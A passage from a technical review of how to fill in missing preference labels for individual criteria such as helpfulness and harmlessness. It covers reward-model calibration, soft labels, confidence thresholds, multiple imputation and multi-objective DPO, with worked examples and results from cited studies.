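| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 400,000 | 76.3% | 80.7% |

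With Gemma 2B, the overall head's accuracy also rose, from 64.2% to 71.0% in the smaller setting and from 68.2% to 72.8% in the larger one.

It is less clear whether the individual ratings became more accurate. In the Mistral experiment with HelpSteer2, RewardBench accuracy rose from 54.3% to 83.6% on safety and from 71.8% to 94.4% on chat, but by less than two points on difficult chat and on reasoning. HelpSteer2 has no safety ratings, so the improvement on safety probably came from the overall comparisons. All the rating heads may have moved closer to overall preference, which is what RewardBench's labels record. For someone imputing correctness labels, that would be a criterion shift, even though it would appear as a higher RewardBench score.

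The paper's theory has a similar limitation. It shows that, under certain assumptions, the average predicted rating r_m and the overall score r_s satisfy

r_m ≥ c × r_s − ε

for constants c and ε. One assumption is that ratings and overall preference are positively correlated. That is reasonable for helpfulness and correctness, but not for criteria that often conflict. The result also gives only a minimum. If c is 0.5 and ε is 1, responses with overall scores of 2 and 3 have minimum ratings of 0 and 0.5, but the first could still have the higher rating.

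A second theorem states that joint training reduces the error of both kinds of head, given enough data. The theorem assumes that both datasets provide evidence about the same ideal shared network, so each adds information about the other's task. The result may not hold if the two tasks compete for the network's limited capacity.

### Missing labels in computer vision

Computer vision researchers have tested masked training more directly, because they can hide labels they already have. Li and colleagues used street photographs labelled with the type of object at each pixel (segmentation) and its distance from the camera (depth). They kept only one of the two kinds of label, chosen at random, for each photograph.

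They compared masked training with two methods that also learn from the unlabelled task. The first requires consistent predictions when the image is cropped. The second, their own, converts the prediction for the unlabelled task and the label for the other task into a common representation and penalises differences between them. An extra term ties this representation to the image, so the network can't avoid the penalty by mapping everything to the same point.

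| Labels and training method | Segmentation overlap (higher is better) | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels, ordinary training | 73.4% | 0.0165 |
| One label, masked loss only | 69.5% | 0.0186 |
| One label, consistency across crops | 71.7% | 0.0178 |
| One label, consistency across tasks | 74.9% | 0.0161 |

With half the labels, the last method beat ordinary training on all of them. It did less well on a smaller set of indoor photographs, where segmentation overlap was 25.8% with masking, 30.4% with this method and 37.0% with full labels. Translating one task's prediction directly into the other's label reduced the overlap to 20.0%, so a poor assumption about how tasks are related can be worse than leaving the missing labels blank.

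In *Multi-Task Self-Training for Learning General Representations*, Ghiasi, Zoph and colleagues (2021) used specialist teacher models to fill in missing labels. They trained teachers to classify images, detect objects and segment scenes, each on its own dataset, and used an existing model as the teacher for depth estimation. Each teacher then labelled the images that lacked labels for its task. Finally, they trained a single student network on both the human labels and the teachers' labels, weighting the two equally.

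They compared this with masked training on three of the datasets. Imputing the missing labels improved results on all six test tasks, by 0.2 to 1.5 points. But they fine-tuned each network on human labels for the test task before testing it, so the comparison measures how useful the learned features were as a starting point, not how accurate the imputed labels were.

A student trained only on a detection teacher's labels scored 20.6 on the teacher's original task, where the teacher scored 26.1. After fine-tuning on a new detection dataset, the student nearly matched the teacher, scoring 86.0 to its 87.6. Imputed preference labels may likewise be more useful for pretraining a reward model that is later fine-tuned on some human labels than as final verdicts.

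More recent vision research also fills in missing labels. In *Multi-Task Label Discovery via Hierarchical Task Tokens for Partially Annotated Dense Predictions*, Zhang and Ye (2024) use learned summaries of each task to generate labels for images that lack them for that task.

These results may not carry over to preference labels. Li and colleagues removed labels at random, so the labelled and unlabelled images were of the same kind, but preference datasets lack whole blocks of labels. Two projects can also define helpfulness differently, whereas depth means the same thing in every photograph.

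A photograph largely determines both its segmentation and its depth, and therefore how the two are related, but a prompt and two responses don't determine preference labels in this way. A network that enforces consistency between helpfulness and harmlessness could impose a relationship that no pair labelled on both criteria supports.

### When sharing helps and when it harms

Sharing is most useful when criteria depend on similar features and labels are scarce. Suppose two criteria give a feature, such as factual accuracy, true weights of a and b. A developer can estimate each weight from that criterion's labels, with variance v, or use the average of the two estimates for both criteria. Averaging halves the variance but introduces an error of (a − b)/2. It gives better estimates when

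(a − b)² < 2v

Suppose v = 20/n, where n is the number of labels for each criterion. If the true weights are 1.0 and 0.8, averaging is better when n is below 1,000. If they are 1 and −1, as they might be for a feature like compliance with a dangerous request, averaging is better only when n is below 10.

A network with separate heads is more flexible than this because its heads can give the same feature opposite weights. Tanwar and Atanasova found interference in mixed helpful-harmless models, which had to express both criteria in a single score. Separate heads remove that constraint, but the criteria can still interfere with each other if they require the shared layers to represent different features.

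Li and colleagues observed such competition on the indoor photographs, even with all the labels present. A shared network had 9% less depth error than separate networks, but 14% more error in predicting which way surfaces face. Reweighting the losses reduced the harm but did not remove it. In Ghiasi and colleagues' experiments, adding only depth labels to a classification network improved depth prediction by 5 points and lowered classification accuracy by 1 point. When they also added segmentation and detection labels, results improved on every test. Developers should therefore check each criterion separately, since an average can hide a loss on one of them.

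Huo and colleagues used a classifier test from the MRMBench benchmark to measure what frozen reward models retain about helpfulness and harmlessness. The benchmark also covers correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and no reward model ranked near the top on all six criteria. This matters for designs like ArmoRM, which add a new head to a frozen network, because the head can't recover information the network has lost.

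Five reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which again suggests that the classifier may simply have chosen the larger class. Huo and colleagues also trained policies with ten reward models and found that each criterion's benchmark score had a correlation above 0.8 with the policies' results on that criterion. The ten models differed in base model and amount of training data, so differences in general quality could explain much of the correlation.

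### Giving the criterion as text

A model can also take the criterion as part of its input. For a written criterion c, the prediction becomes

P(A preferred to B on c) = σ(r(c, x, A) − r(c, x, B))

Each available label is paired with a description of its criterion to make one training example, so missing labels don't need to be masked. A developer can also give a general-purpose language model the criterion and ask for a verdict. A model used this way, called a prompted judge, can do the same job without special training.

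Either kind of model can label any column of the table, including one with no human labels. It can also get around differences between labelling rules. A model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness labels learns Anthropic's treatment of refusals, but a developer can give a judge the BeaverTails definition and ask it to apply that instead. The result then depends on how closely the judge follows that definition.

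*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark to measure this. Its 3,725 pairs of responses involve text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Annotators wrote specific criteria for the pairs, such as whether a response discourages unethical behaviour, and three people labelled each pair on the stated criterion.

They also trained a reward model on 248,000 general preference pairs and 69,000 pairs with a written criterion. GPT-4o wrote these criteria and their labels, and three other models checked them. Accuracy on the benchmark, excluding ties, depended heavily on the pairs with a written criterion.

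| Training of the same base model | Text pairs | All nine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 62.2% |
| General preferences only | 62.3% | 65.9% |
| General preferences and written criteria | 85.8% | 73.7% |

Training on general preferences alone made the model almost 12 points worse at applying a stated criterion to text. Ordinary reward-model training seems to teach a fixed idea of what is better, which overrides the stated criterion. Adding a criterion's name to the input isn't enough to make an ordinary reward model flexible.

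Prompted judges did slightly better on text, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma 3 27B both scored 88.3%. Over the whole benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 71.6% when it compared two responses directly, but only 53.3% when it rated them one at a time.

Judges also have biases. Jin and colleagues first asked two judges for a verdict without any criterion, then split the pairs by whether that verdict matched the criterion's label. With the criterion supplied, accuracy was 26.3% lower on the mismatched pairs than on the matched ones for GPT-4o-mini, and 18.5% lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of this gap comes from the selection, because the judge had already got all the matched pairs right without the criterion. The gap is still a concern for imputation, because the most useful labels for learning trade-offs are those that differ from a general impression of quality. Both judges date from 2024,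 and current models may follow criteria more closely.

In robotics, *Masked IRL* (2025) reports that a reward model given a description of the user's preference can still rely on irrelevant details that happened to correlate with the training labels. The paper's method identifies which details the description makes irrelevant and penalises the model if changing them alters the reward. For preference labels, the equivalent would be to check that a correctness score stays the same when only the tone of a response changes.

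#### RMGAP's comparison of judges and reward models

Zhou and Li's RMGAP benchmark has 1,097 items, each with four responses that differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and organisation. Each request, such as one for an explanation of armed robbery for teenagers, suits only one response. Every request also has two paraphrases, which test whether a model's ranking depends on the wording.

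The best-of-N score is the share of requests for which a model ranks the intended response first. Random guessing would get 25%. A prompted judge scored highest, but a much smaller trained reward model scored almost as high and was far more consistent.

| Model | Method | Intended response ranked first | Same ranking for all three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Prompted, ranks all four together | 49.3% | 16.3% |
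| Qwen3-235B | Prompted, rates one at a time | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Prompted, ranks all four together | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | Trained reward model | 49.2% | 58.0% |

The consistency test is strict, because any change in the order of the four responses counts as a failure. Consistency is also of little value without accuracy, since a model that ignored the request and always preferred the longest response would be perfectly consistent. Even so, the judges' results suggest that a developer who imputes labels with one wording of the criterion could get noticeably different labels with another wording. Running the judge with several wordings would show which labels are stable.

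Of these benchmarks, RMGAP comes closest to a current comparison between reward models and prompted judges, but its reward models were trained on general preferences, not a single criterion. It also tests style, and its developers removed refusals from the safety items, so it can't show which method would better impute helpfulness labels for red-team pairs. A direct test would give a helpfulness-only reward model and a prompted judge the same pairs and compare both with hidden human helpfulness labels. PKU-SafeRLHF has such labels, but its annotators received advice from GPT-4, which could unfairly favour a judge with similar preferences.

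## Turning reward scores into labels

Once a model has scored both responses, the developer has to decide what to write in the empty cell. Suppose a helpfulness model gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.8. The margin is 0.4, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives A about a 60% chance of being preferred. The developer can record this in four ways.

| Output | Entry | What it keeps |
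|---|---|---|
| Hard label | A is better | Which response scored higher |
| Soft label | 0.60 | The winner and the strength of the prediction, as a probability |
| Margin label | 0.4 | The winner and the strength of the prediction, in the model's own units |
| No label | *empty* | Nothing, but the pair can still go to a human annotator |

A prompted judge can supply a soft label even though it doesn't produce scores. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) suggests averaging the judge's verdicts over several runs, or using the probabilities it assigns to the words for each verdict.

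### What a hard label hides

If the 60% is accurate, people would choose the higher-scoring response in 60 of 100 pairs like this one and the other response in 40. Hard labels record the higher-scoring response as the winner in all 100, and nothing marks the 40 errors as doubtful.

A model trained on these labels will tend to become too confident. If it predicts the higher-scoring response with 95% probability, its average Bradley–Terry penalty against people's actual choices is 1.23. That is worse than the 0.69 penalty for a model that has learned nothing and predicts 50% for every pair. Predicting 60% would lower the penalty to 0.67.

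Soft labels avoid this. If t is the recorded probability that A is better and d is the margin of the model in training, the penalty is

−t ln σ(d) − (1 − t) ln(1 − σ(d))

which is lowest when σ(d) equals t. With t = 0.60, training pulls the margin towards 0.4 and no further. With a hard label, t is 1 and a larger margin always lowers the penalty.

A margin label holds the same information as a soft label if the formula's probabilities are accurate. Developers can also use margins to weight pairs or to train on the clearest ones first, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes.

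Even a soft label doesn't show the reason for the uncertainty. A label of 60 to 40 could mean that annotators would split that way on the pair, or that they would all agree but the reward model can't predict which response they would choose.

### Why margins from different models aren't comparable

Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss, so training doesn't determine the level of those scores. In theory it does determine their scale, since a margin of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 that the higher-scoring response is preferred. In practice, a model that already ranks all its training pairs correctly can reduce its loss further by doubling every score, so the size of its margins depends partly on when training stops.

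Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, trained the same small reward model three times on the same data, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on new pairs stayed between 74.3% and 74.9%, but the average margin size ranged from 1.45 to 1.57. A model trained with a different loss had an average margin size of 1.22 and an accuracy of 73.8%. These models all learned a single overall preference. Models for separate criteria also differ in their training pairs and in how consistently annotators applied the criterion, so their scales probably differ more.

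Inflated margins can change the label when a developer combines criteria. Suppose the helpfulness model scores A 2.0 higher than B, and the harmlessness model scores B 1.2 higher than A. With equal weights, A wins. But if the helpfulness model's margins are twice as large as its accuracy justifies, its corrected margin is 1.0 and B wins.

Calibrating the scores doesn't show how important each criterion is relative to the others, so the developer still has to choose the weights. A large calibrated margin means that nearly all annotators would choose the same response, but they might do so because the other one contains a trivial mistake.

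### Temperature scaling

A reward model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its predictions are right. When it gives a response a 70% chance of being preferred, people should prefer that response 70% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers group the predictions by probability, find the gap between the predicted and actual frequency in each group, and average the gaps. *RewardUQ* (2026) includes every pair in both orders, reversing the label when the responses are swapped, because the order of the two responses in a dataset is arbitrary.

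Temperature scaling is a simple way to improve calibration. It divides every margin by a positive number T, the temperature:

P(A preferred to B) = σ((r(A) − r(B)) / T)

The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest average penalty on labelled pairs held out from training. As *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) explains, a T above 1 makes the predictions less confident, a T below 1 makes them more confident, and neither changes the predicted winner. Suppose a model gives its predicted winner an 88% chance in pairs with a margin of 2.0, but is right on only 73% of them. Setting T to 2 reduces that margin to 1.0, which corresponds to 73%. In the opening example, the same T would reduce the margin from 0.4 to 0.2 and the soft label from 0.60 to 0.55.

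A developer filling in missing labels usually has only labelled source pairs for fitting the temperature, and the result may not suit the target pairs. In Le and colleagues' transfer experiments, a Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 was 79% accurate there and 61% accurate on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs. If its margins were equally large on both datasets, a temperature that calibrated it on HelpSteer3 would leave it overconfident by about 18 percentage points on Anthropic's pairs. The developer could not detect this without labels for those pairs.

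*Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) found this problem in models that return probabilities for a set of possible decisions. Temperature scaling raised two models' scores on the OpenDecisions benchmark by 6.7 and 10.0 points, but temperatures fitted on a separate calibration set didn't always transfer well to the benchmark. The researchers therefore replaced any fitted temperature below 1 with 1, so that calibration could never make a prediction more confident. The same rule would be sensible for imputed labels, although it doesn't help when the fitted temperature is above 1 but still too low.

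If the higher-scoring response is usually the wrong one, no positive temperature can reverse the predictions, and the best the method can do is make T so large that every prediction approaches 50%. A single temperature also can't correct a model that is overconfident about dangerous requests and underconfident about recipes. *Releasing the Inner Jev* fits a separate temperature for each type of question, and a developer with labels for each kind of conversation could do the same.

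### A test of soft labels

Lin and colleagues tested what soft labels do to a reward model. They used 99,926 training pairs from sources including UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, and gave each pair one of four kinds of label:

- the original hard label
- a soft label specific to that pair
- the average soft label for the pair's source
- a soft label taken from another pair in the same source.

With five training losses and three random seeds, this made 60 reward models.

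Every soft version came within one percentage point of the accuracy of hard labels. Under the standard Bradley–Terry loss, the differences were −0.09 points for average labels, 0.00 for pair-specific labels and +0.07 for shuffled labels. Margins, however, shrank to about 90% of their original size with pair-specific labels, 83% with average labels and 82% with shuffled labels. Pair-specific labels kept the largest margins of the three under all five losses.

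Surprisingly, shuffling the labels between pairs didn't reduce accuracy. One likely reason is that the labels only ranged from 0.905 to 0.995 and always favoured the same response as the original label, so shuffling couldn't reverse a preference. Larger margins also didn't mean clearly better probabilities. After Lin and colleagues fitted a temperature for each model, the difference in average penalty between pair-specific and shuffled labels was too small to distinguish from chance.

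Imputed labels would be much softer, with many near 0.60, and some would favour the wrong response, so the study doesn't show that hard and soft imputed labels are equally good. It still shows that a developer can't judge a labelling rule by accuracy alone, because rules with the same accuracy can produce margins of different sizes, which affect any weighted sum of criteria.

### Leaving uncertain pairs unlabelled

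A confidence threshold fills in a missing label only when the reward model's predicted probability is far enough from 50%. This makes the labels more accurate, but it also changes which pairs are labeled.

| Predicted probability | Pairs | Correct labels | Conflicts between the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 400 | 360 | 40 |
| 70% | 300 | 210 | 120 |
| 55% | 300 | 165 | 180 |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 735 | 340 |

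A threshold of 80% keeps only the first row. Accuracy rises from 73.5% to 90%, and the share of conflicts falls from 34% to 10%. The policy then trains on few of the pairs that contain information about how to trade one criterion against the other, and on none of the near-ties.

A real threshold may not remove this many conflicts, depending on the reward model. A model that strongly favors detailed answers could be most confident when one response complies with a dangerous request and the other refuses. The threshold would then keep these conflicts, including any that the model confidently mislabels.

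The labels a confidence threshold removes are still missing at random in Rubin's sense, because the reward model's confidence depends only on the text. But the threshold may leave some kinds of pairs with almost no labels, which weakens coverage. The threshold also needs a calibrated scale, because a minimum margin of 1 would keep many more labels from a model with large margins than from one with small margins.

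#### Semi-DPO

*Learning from Noisy Preferences* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses thresholds in Semi-DPO, a method for training image generators. Liu and colleagues started with 851,293 pairs of images, each with a human label for overall preference. They scored the images with five existing reward models, some of which mainly reflect visual appeal and others how well the image matches the prompt. They trusted a human label only if all five models agreed with it, which left 176,999 pairs, or 21%. They treated the rest as unlabelled.

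After training on the trusted pairs, the image generator served as an implicit reward model, using its own probabilities to label the remaining pairs. The generator removes noise from an image in steps, so it could label a pair differently at each step. Liu and colleagues initially kept the most confident 20% of labels at each stage of denoising. On held-out trusted pairs, accuracy was 72–73% at the least noisy stages and 59% at the noisiest. They raised the confidence threshold wherever accuracy was below 70%.

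One round of training with the imputed labels improved the results considerably, and a second round added little. On one set of prompts, a preference score not used in the filtering rose from 10.55 to 11.02 after the first round and 11.03 after the second, compared with 9.64 for the original generator. Each round also added 4,000 training steps to the initial 1,600, so the imputed labels may not account for the whole gain.

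The accuracy figures of 59–73% come from pairs on which a human and five reward models all agreed. These are probably the easiest pairs in the dataset, so accuracy on the unlabelled pairs may be lower. Lin and colleagues found a large difference of this kind when they split their test pairs by how strongly a simpler model supported the recorded choice. The Bradley–Terry models with hard labels were right on 90% of the better-supported half and 57% of the other half.

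Both of these splits use an existing human label, so a developer can't apply them to an empty cell. The threshold on the model's own margin can be used for criterion-specific labels. But Semi-DPO's labelled and unlabelled images came from one dataset, so its results are weak evidence of how well the threshold would work on pairs collected for another purpose.

#### SSPO's threshold for single responses

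*Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) presents SSPO, a method that labels responses that have no partner to be compared with. Each response's score is its average log-probability per token under the policy. SSPO uses a small set of labelled pairs to find the cut-off score that separates winning from losing responses with the fewest errors. Unpaired responses that score above the cut-off get the hard label "winning", and those below it get "losing".

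This is harder than comparing two responses to the same prompt, where any effect of the prompt cancels out. A response can score highly just because the prompt has a predictable answer.

Lee and colleagues prove that a cut-off separating all winners from all losers probably exists if the two groups of scores are far enough apart. For 611 pairs and a 95% guarantee, their condition requires the two averages to be about nine standard deviations apart if both groups have the same spread. By comparison, if all scores are independent and normally distributed and a model ranks 75% of pairs correctly, the averages are only about one standard deviation apart, and the best cut-off labels 68% of single responses correctly.

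SSPO nevertheless worked well in some experiments. Lee and colleagues used 611 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback and 20,786 unpaired responses from UltraChat, a dataset of AI-written conversations. Training relied only on the labelled pairs at first, then gradually shifted towards the unpaired responses. The resulting Mistral 7B model had a length-adjusted win rate of 26.7% on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. The best rival method reached 18.2% with the same labelled pairs and 19.1% with ten times as many. With Llama 3, SSPO had no advantage at 611 pairs (14.8% against 14.9%) but led at 6,113 (20.7% against 16.7%).

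These win rates don't show how many of the imputed labels were correct. The UltraChat responses were also useful examples of good writing. In one case Lee and colleagues describe, the policy gave sewing instructions in the same step-by-step format as an UltraChat response.

A toy experiment raises the same doubt. The correct rule was to prefer the shortest word in a list to the longest, but Lee and colleagues swapped half the labels, which removed all information about the rule. SSPO still scored 75.7% with ten labelled pairs, so something other than the labels must have helped it. With 100 pairs, it scored 56.3%.

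### Multiple imputation

Multiple imputation, which Rubin developed for surveys, fills the table several times to show how much the results depend on the imputed labels. For preference data, it would work like this:

1. Train several reward models, each on a different random resample of the source pairs.
2. Let each model fill one copy of the table, drawing every missing label at random from its predicted probability. In the opening example, A would win in about 60% of the copies.
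3. Calculate the quantity of interest separately in each copy.
4. Combine the results with Rubin's rules.

Resampling matters because drawing labels repeatedly from a single reward model assumes its probabilities are exactly right. With several models, the developer can also see why a soft label is near 0.60. If all the models predict about 60%, annotators may be divided. If some predict 95% and others 20%, the source pairs aren't enough to determine the probability.

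If there are m copies, W is the average of the m ordinary sampling variances and B is the variance between the m estimates, Rubin's rules give

total variance = W + (1 + 1/m) × B

and the combined estimate is the average of the m estimates. Suppose five copies of a table of 1,000 pairs give conflict rates of 28%, 31%, 27%, 33% and 31%. The average is 30%. In squared percentage points, W is 2.1 and B is 6, so the total variance is 2.1 + 1.2 × 6 = 9.3 and the standard error is about 3.0 points. An analyst with only one copy would report about 1.4 points, which is less than half of the real uncertainty.

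This takes little compute for a conflict rate, but it would take a lot for a policy, because each copy needs its own training run. In Liu and colleagues' work, one standard preference-training run for a fairly small image generator took 192 GPU-hours, so five would take 960, plus the compute for the reward models. Large language models would also need five times the compute of a single run, and each run would take much more. Rubin's rules could give an average refusal rate for the five policies and its uncertainty, but they can't merge the policies into the one the developer needs to release.

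Soft labels are a compromise that takes less compute. Because the penalty is linear in t, averaging it over five copies in which A wins three times and B twice is the same as training once with t = 0.60. This keeps the average prediction but doesn't show how much the trained policy would vary from copy to copy.

### Correcting a shared bias

If every reward model scores refusals higher for the same wrong reason, all the copies will contain the same error and B will stay small. Correcting a shared bias requires human labels on the target pairs.

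Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, build such a correction into the labels themselves. Human annotators label n of the N pairs, chosen at random. Pairs without a human label keep the model's probability p. For the others, where z is 1 if the annotator chose A and 0 if they chose B, the training label becomes

p + (N/n) × (z − p)

Suppose the model predicts 0.60 for a group of pairs in which people choose A only 30% of the time, and annotators label a quarter of the pairs. The human-labelled pairs then get a training label of 2.2 when the annotator chose A and −1.8 when they chose B. The average over the whole group is 0.30, which is correct, even though 2.2 and −1.8 aren't probabilities.

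In experiments with image generators, Pham and colleagues nearly matched the results of full human labelling with a quarter of the human labels. The labelling model must not be trained on the labels used to correct it, because its errors on them would then look too small.

With fewer human labels, the corrections become extreme. If annotators gave helpfulness labels to 400 of Anthropic's 44,000 red-team pairs, N/n would be 110. A prediction of 0.60 would become a training label of either 44.6 or −65.4, and a few hundred pairs could dominate training.

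## Training a policy on imputed labels and margins

The harm from a wrong imputed value depends on how the training method uses it. Some methods put the imputed margin directly into the loss, while others use it only to decide which pairs to train on.

### Direct preference optimization

Developers often train a policy by reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, pursues the same goal using only a fixed set of labelled pairs. The goal is to maximise the average of

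r(x, y) − β ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where π is the policy, π_ref is the model before training, and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. The policy that maximises this is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward that Razin and colleagues studied. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it in practice, but it depends only on the prompt and therefore cancels out of the margin. Let D be the policy's log-ratio difference,

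D = ln[π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)] − ln[π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)]

The margin between A and B is then βD, and the DPO loss for a pair in which annotators preferred A is −ln σ(βD). If D is 2, training has multiplied the odds of the policy writing A rather than B by e², or about 7.4.

### Adding margins for the other criteria

*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* extends DPO to several criteria. Its method, multi-objective DPO (MODPO), trains on pairs labelled for one criterion, k, and uses reward models to score the other criteria.

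Suppose there are two criteria, k and j, with weights w_k and w_j that add up to 1. The policy should maximise the weighted sum of the two rewards, so the ideal policy satisfies

βD = w_k m_k + w_j m_j

where m_k and m_j are the true margins of A over B on each criterion. The labels give evidence about m_k only, since annotators choose A with probability σ(m_k). Rearranging the equation gives

m_k = (βD − w_j m_j) / w_k

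The true m_j is unknown, so the developer replaces it with a reward model's estimate, m̂_j. For a pair in which A won on criterion k, the loss is

−ln σ((βD − w_j m̂_j) / w_k)

With more criteria, the subtracted term is the weighted sum of all their estimated margins.

Subtracting the margin from βD leaves the helpfulness part, which is all the helpfulness label should account for. If A is also less harmful, βD has to be larger for enough to remain after the subtraction, so A still gains from being less harmful.

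For example, suppose A won on helpfulness, both weights are 0.5, and the harmlessness model puts B ahead by 1.2. At the start of training D is 0, so the expression inside σ is 1.2. The size of the training step is proportional to 1 − σ(1.2), which is about 0.23. If the harmlessness model instead put A ahead by 1.2, this factor would be about 0.77, and training would push the policy towards A more than three times as hard.

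The recorded label sets the direction of a step and the imputed margin changes only its size, so both steps favour A. The policy can still learn to prefer the less helpful but less harmful response if annotators' choices on similar pairs are split, because steps in opposite directions then balance.

### How a margin error reaches the policy

At the optimum, the predicted probability for criterion k matches the annotators' choices, so

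βD = w_k m_k + w_j m̂_j

The policy therefore combines the true margin on the labelled criterion with the estimated margin on the other. If the estimate is too high by ε, D is too high by

w_j ε / β

With w_j = 0.5, ε = 0.4 and β = 0.1, the shift is 2, which makes the relative odds of A and B wrong by a factor of about 7.4. An error of 0.4 is modest. It occurs when a reward model assigns A a 60% chance of being less harmful but annotators would be evenly split.

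An error of 0.4 in one margin can reverse the policy's preference. Suppose A's true margin over B is 0.5 on helpfulness and −0.7 on harmlessness. The correct D is (0.25 − 0.35) / 0.1 = −1, so training should multiply the odds in favour of B by 2.7. If the harmlessness margin is estimated at −0.3, D becomes +1, and training multiplies the odds in favour of A by 2.7.

A larger β reduces the shift, but does so by making the policy learn less. With β = 0.5, the error moves D by only 0.4, but the correct value of D also shrinks, from −1 to −0.2, so the error still reverses the preference.

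Collecting more helpfulness labels doesn't correct the error either, because it only makes the estimate of m_k more precise. If the harmlessness margins are all twice as large as they should be, giving the two criteria equal weights in effect gives harmlessness twice the weight of helpfulness.

The calculation treats each pair separately, as if the policy could fit every margin exactly. A real policy generalises across similar pairs, so errors that vary at random between them can partly cancel out. But if a harmlessness model consistently overrates refusals, its errors would shift the margins in the same direction and would not cancel out.

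MODPO can run without human preference labels. The developer picks the winner of each pair at random, and these labels stand for a dummy criterion whose true margin is zero, so the policy learns only from the reward models' margins. With a single reward model at full weight, the same error of 0.4 would shift D by 4 and change the relative odds by a factor of about 55.

### MODPO with and without input shift

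The safety experiment in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* used 10,000 BeaverTails pairs with human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers trained a harmlessness model on the harmlessness labels, then used its margins while training the policy on the helpfulness labels. Both sets of labels covered the same responses, so the experiment did not test input shift.

In one version, they replaced the human labels with labels from two existing reward models, which they could also use to score the trained policies. These policies traded off helpfulness and harmlessness at least as well as policies trained with reinforcement learning, and training one took 4.0 GPU-hours instead of 13.8. Explicit and implicit harmlessness models worked about equally well as sources of the margin. Razin and colleagues found a clear difference between the two kinds on reworded responses,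 but here the harmlessness model was not applied to unfamiliar wording.

In *Reward Consistency*, Xu, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran MODPO on datasets from different projects. They trained a harmlessness reward model on 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and used it to compute margins for helpfulness pairs from UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2. They gave harmlessness a weight of only 0.1. They measured harmlessness as the share of responses to dangerous requests that the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 labeled harmless. For helpfulness, they had GPT-4o compare each policy's answers to ordinary requests with the starting model's.

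| Training | Harmless responses (UltraFeedback) | Helpfulness win rate (UltraFeedback) | Harmless responses (HelpSteer2) | Helpfulness win rate (HelpSteer2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 50.0% | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 38.5% | 77.2% | 30.0% | 68.3% |
| MODPO with harmlessness margins | 42.5% | 79.0% | 48.5% | 68.0% |

Training with the imputed margins raised the harmless share by 4 points on UltraFeedback and 18 on HelpSteer2 compared with training on helpfulness alone, with almost no loss of helpfulness. The margins therefore carried some useful information across datasets. The experiment doesn't show whether the weaker result on UltraFeedback came from errors in the margins or from the low weight on harmlessness.

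### Selecting pairs by preference divergence

In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) start with data much like the incomplete label table. Each pair has a label on one criterion. The researchers estimate its labels on the other criteria with reward models and use these estimates to decide which pairs to keep.

They built these datasets from UltraFeedback, which rates responses on four criteria, and HelpSteer, which uses five. For each prompt, they took the response with the highest average rating and paired it with another chosen at random. They then picked one criterion at random, labelled the pair on it and set the other ratings aside. This produced 63,452 pairs from UltraFeedback and 18,010 from HelpSteer.

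#### Estimating the missing criteria

Zhang and colleagues trained one 3-billion-parameter reward model for all criteria, using 30% of the pairs. They gave it a different written instruction for each criterion, such as to value factual accuracy and avoid speculation. The model then scored every pair on the criteria for which that pair had no label.

To stop the model from simply preferring long responses, they included more training pairs in which the shorter response won. They also subtracted a small amount from each margin per token of extra length, in both training and prediction. A flexible enough reward model could learn to cancel this second correction, so any benefit depends on stopping training before that happens. In an experiment with a Qwen policy, the correction raised the final win rate from 11.7% to 13.8%.

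Finally, they divided each criterion's margins by a high percentile of their absolute values and clipped the results to the range −1 to 1. This prevents a criterion with large raw margins from dominating the sum, but it doesn't calibrate the margins, because a criterion that the model predicts poorly is scaled to the same range as one it predicts well.

#### From margins to a subset

The preference divergence of a pair is

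PD = −(sum of the labelled winner's estimated margins on the other criteria)

A negative PD means that the other criteria, taken together, support the label. If response A won on truthfulness and its estimated margins are +0.8 for helpfulness, +0.5 for honesty and −0.2 for instruction-following, PD is −1.1. In a second pair, the winner's margins on those criteria are −0.6, −0.3 and +0.1, so PD is +0.8.

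The quantity comes from a multi-criterion version of DPO that Zhang and colleagues call direct fine-grained preference optimization (DFPO). With κ criteria, its loss is

−ln σ(κβD + PD)

which is the MODPO loss with equal weights. At the start of training, the steps for the two example pairs are proportional to 0.75 and 0.31, so the first pair has more than twice the influence of the second.

Zhang and colleagues keep the pairs with the most negative PD and train on them with ordinary DPO, without these weights. They prove that this selection minimises both an upper and a lower bound on the DFPO loss, under assumptions that include knowing the true margins on the other criteria. The theorem therefore doesn't cover errors in the imputed margins. A selection that minimises both bounds also may not minimise the loss itself.

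#### How accurate the estimates are

To check the estimates for each criterion, Zhang and colleagues compared the reward model's predictions with the real preferences they had set aside, using pairs labelled for other criteria. They show the disagreement rates in heatmaps and describe the rates as "generally low".

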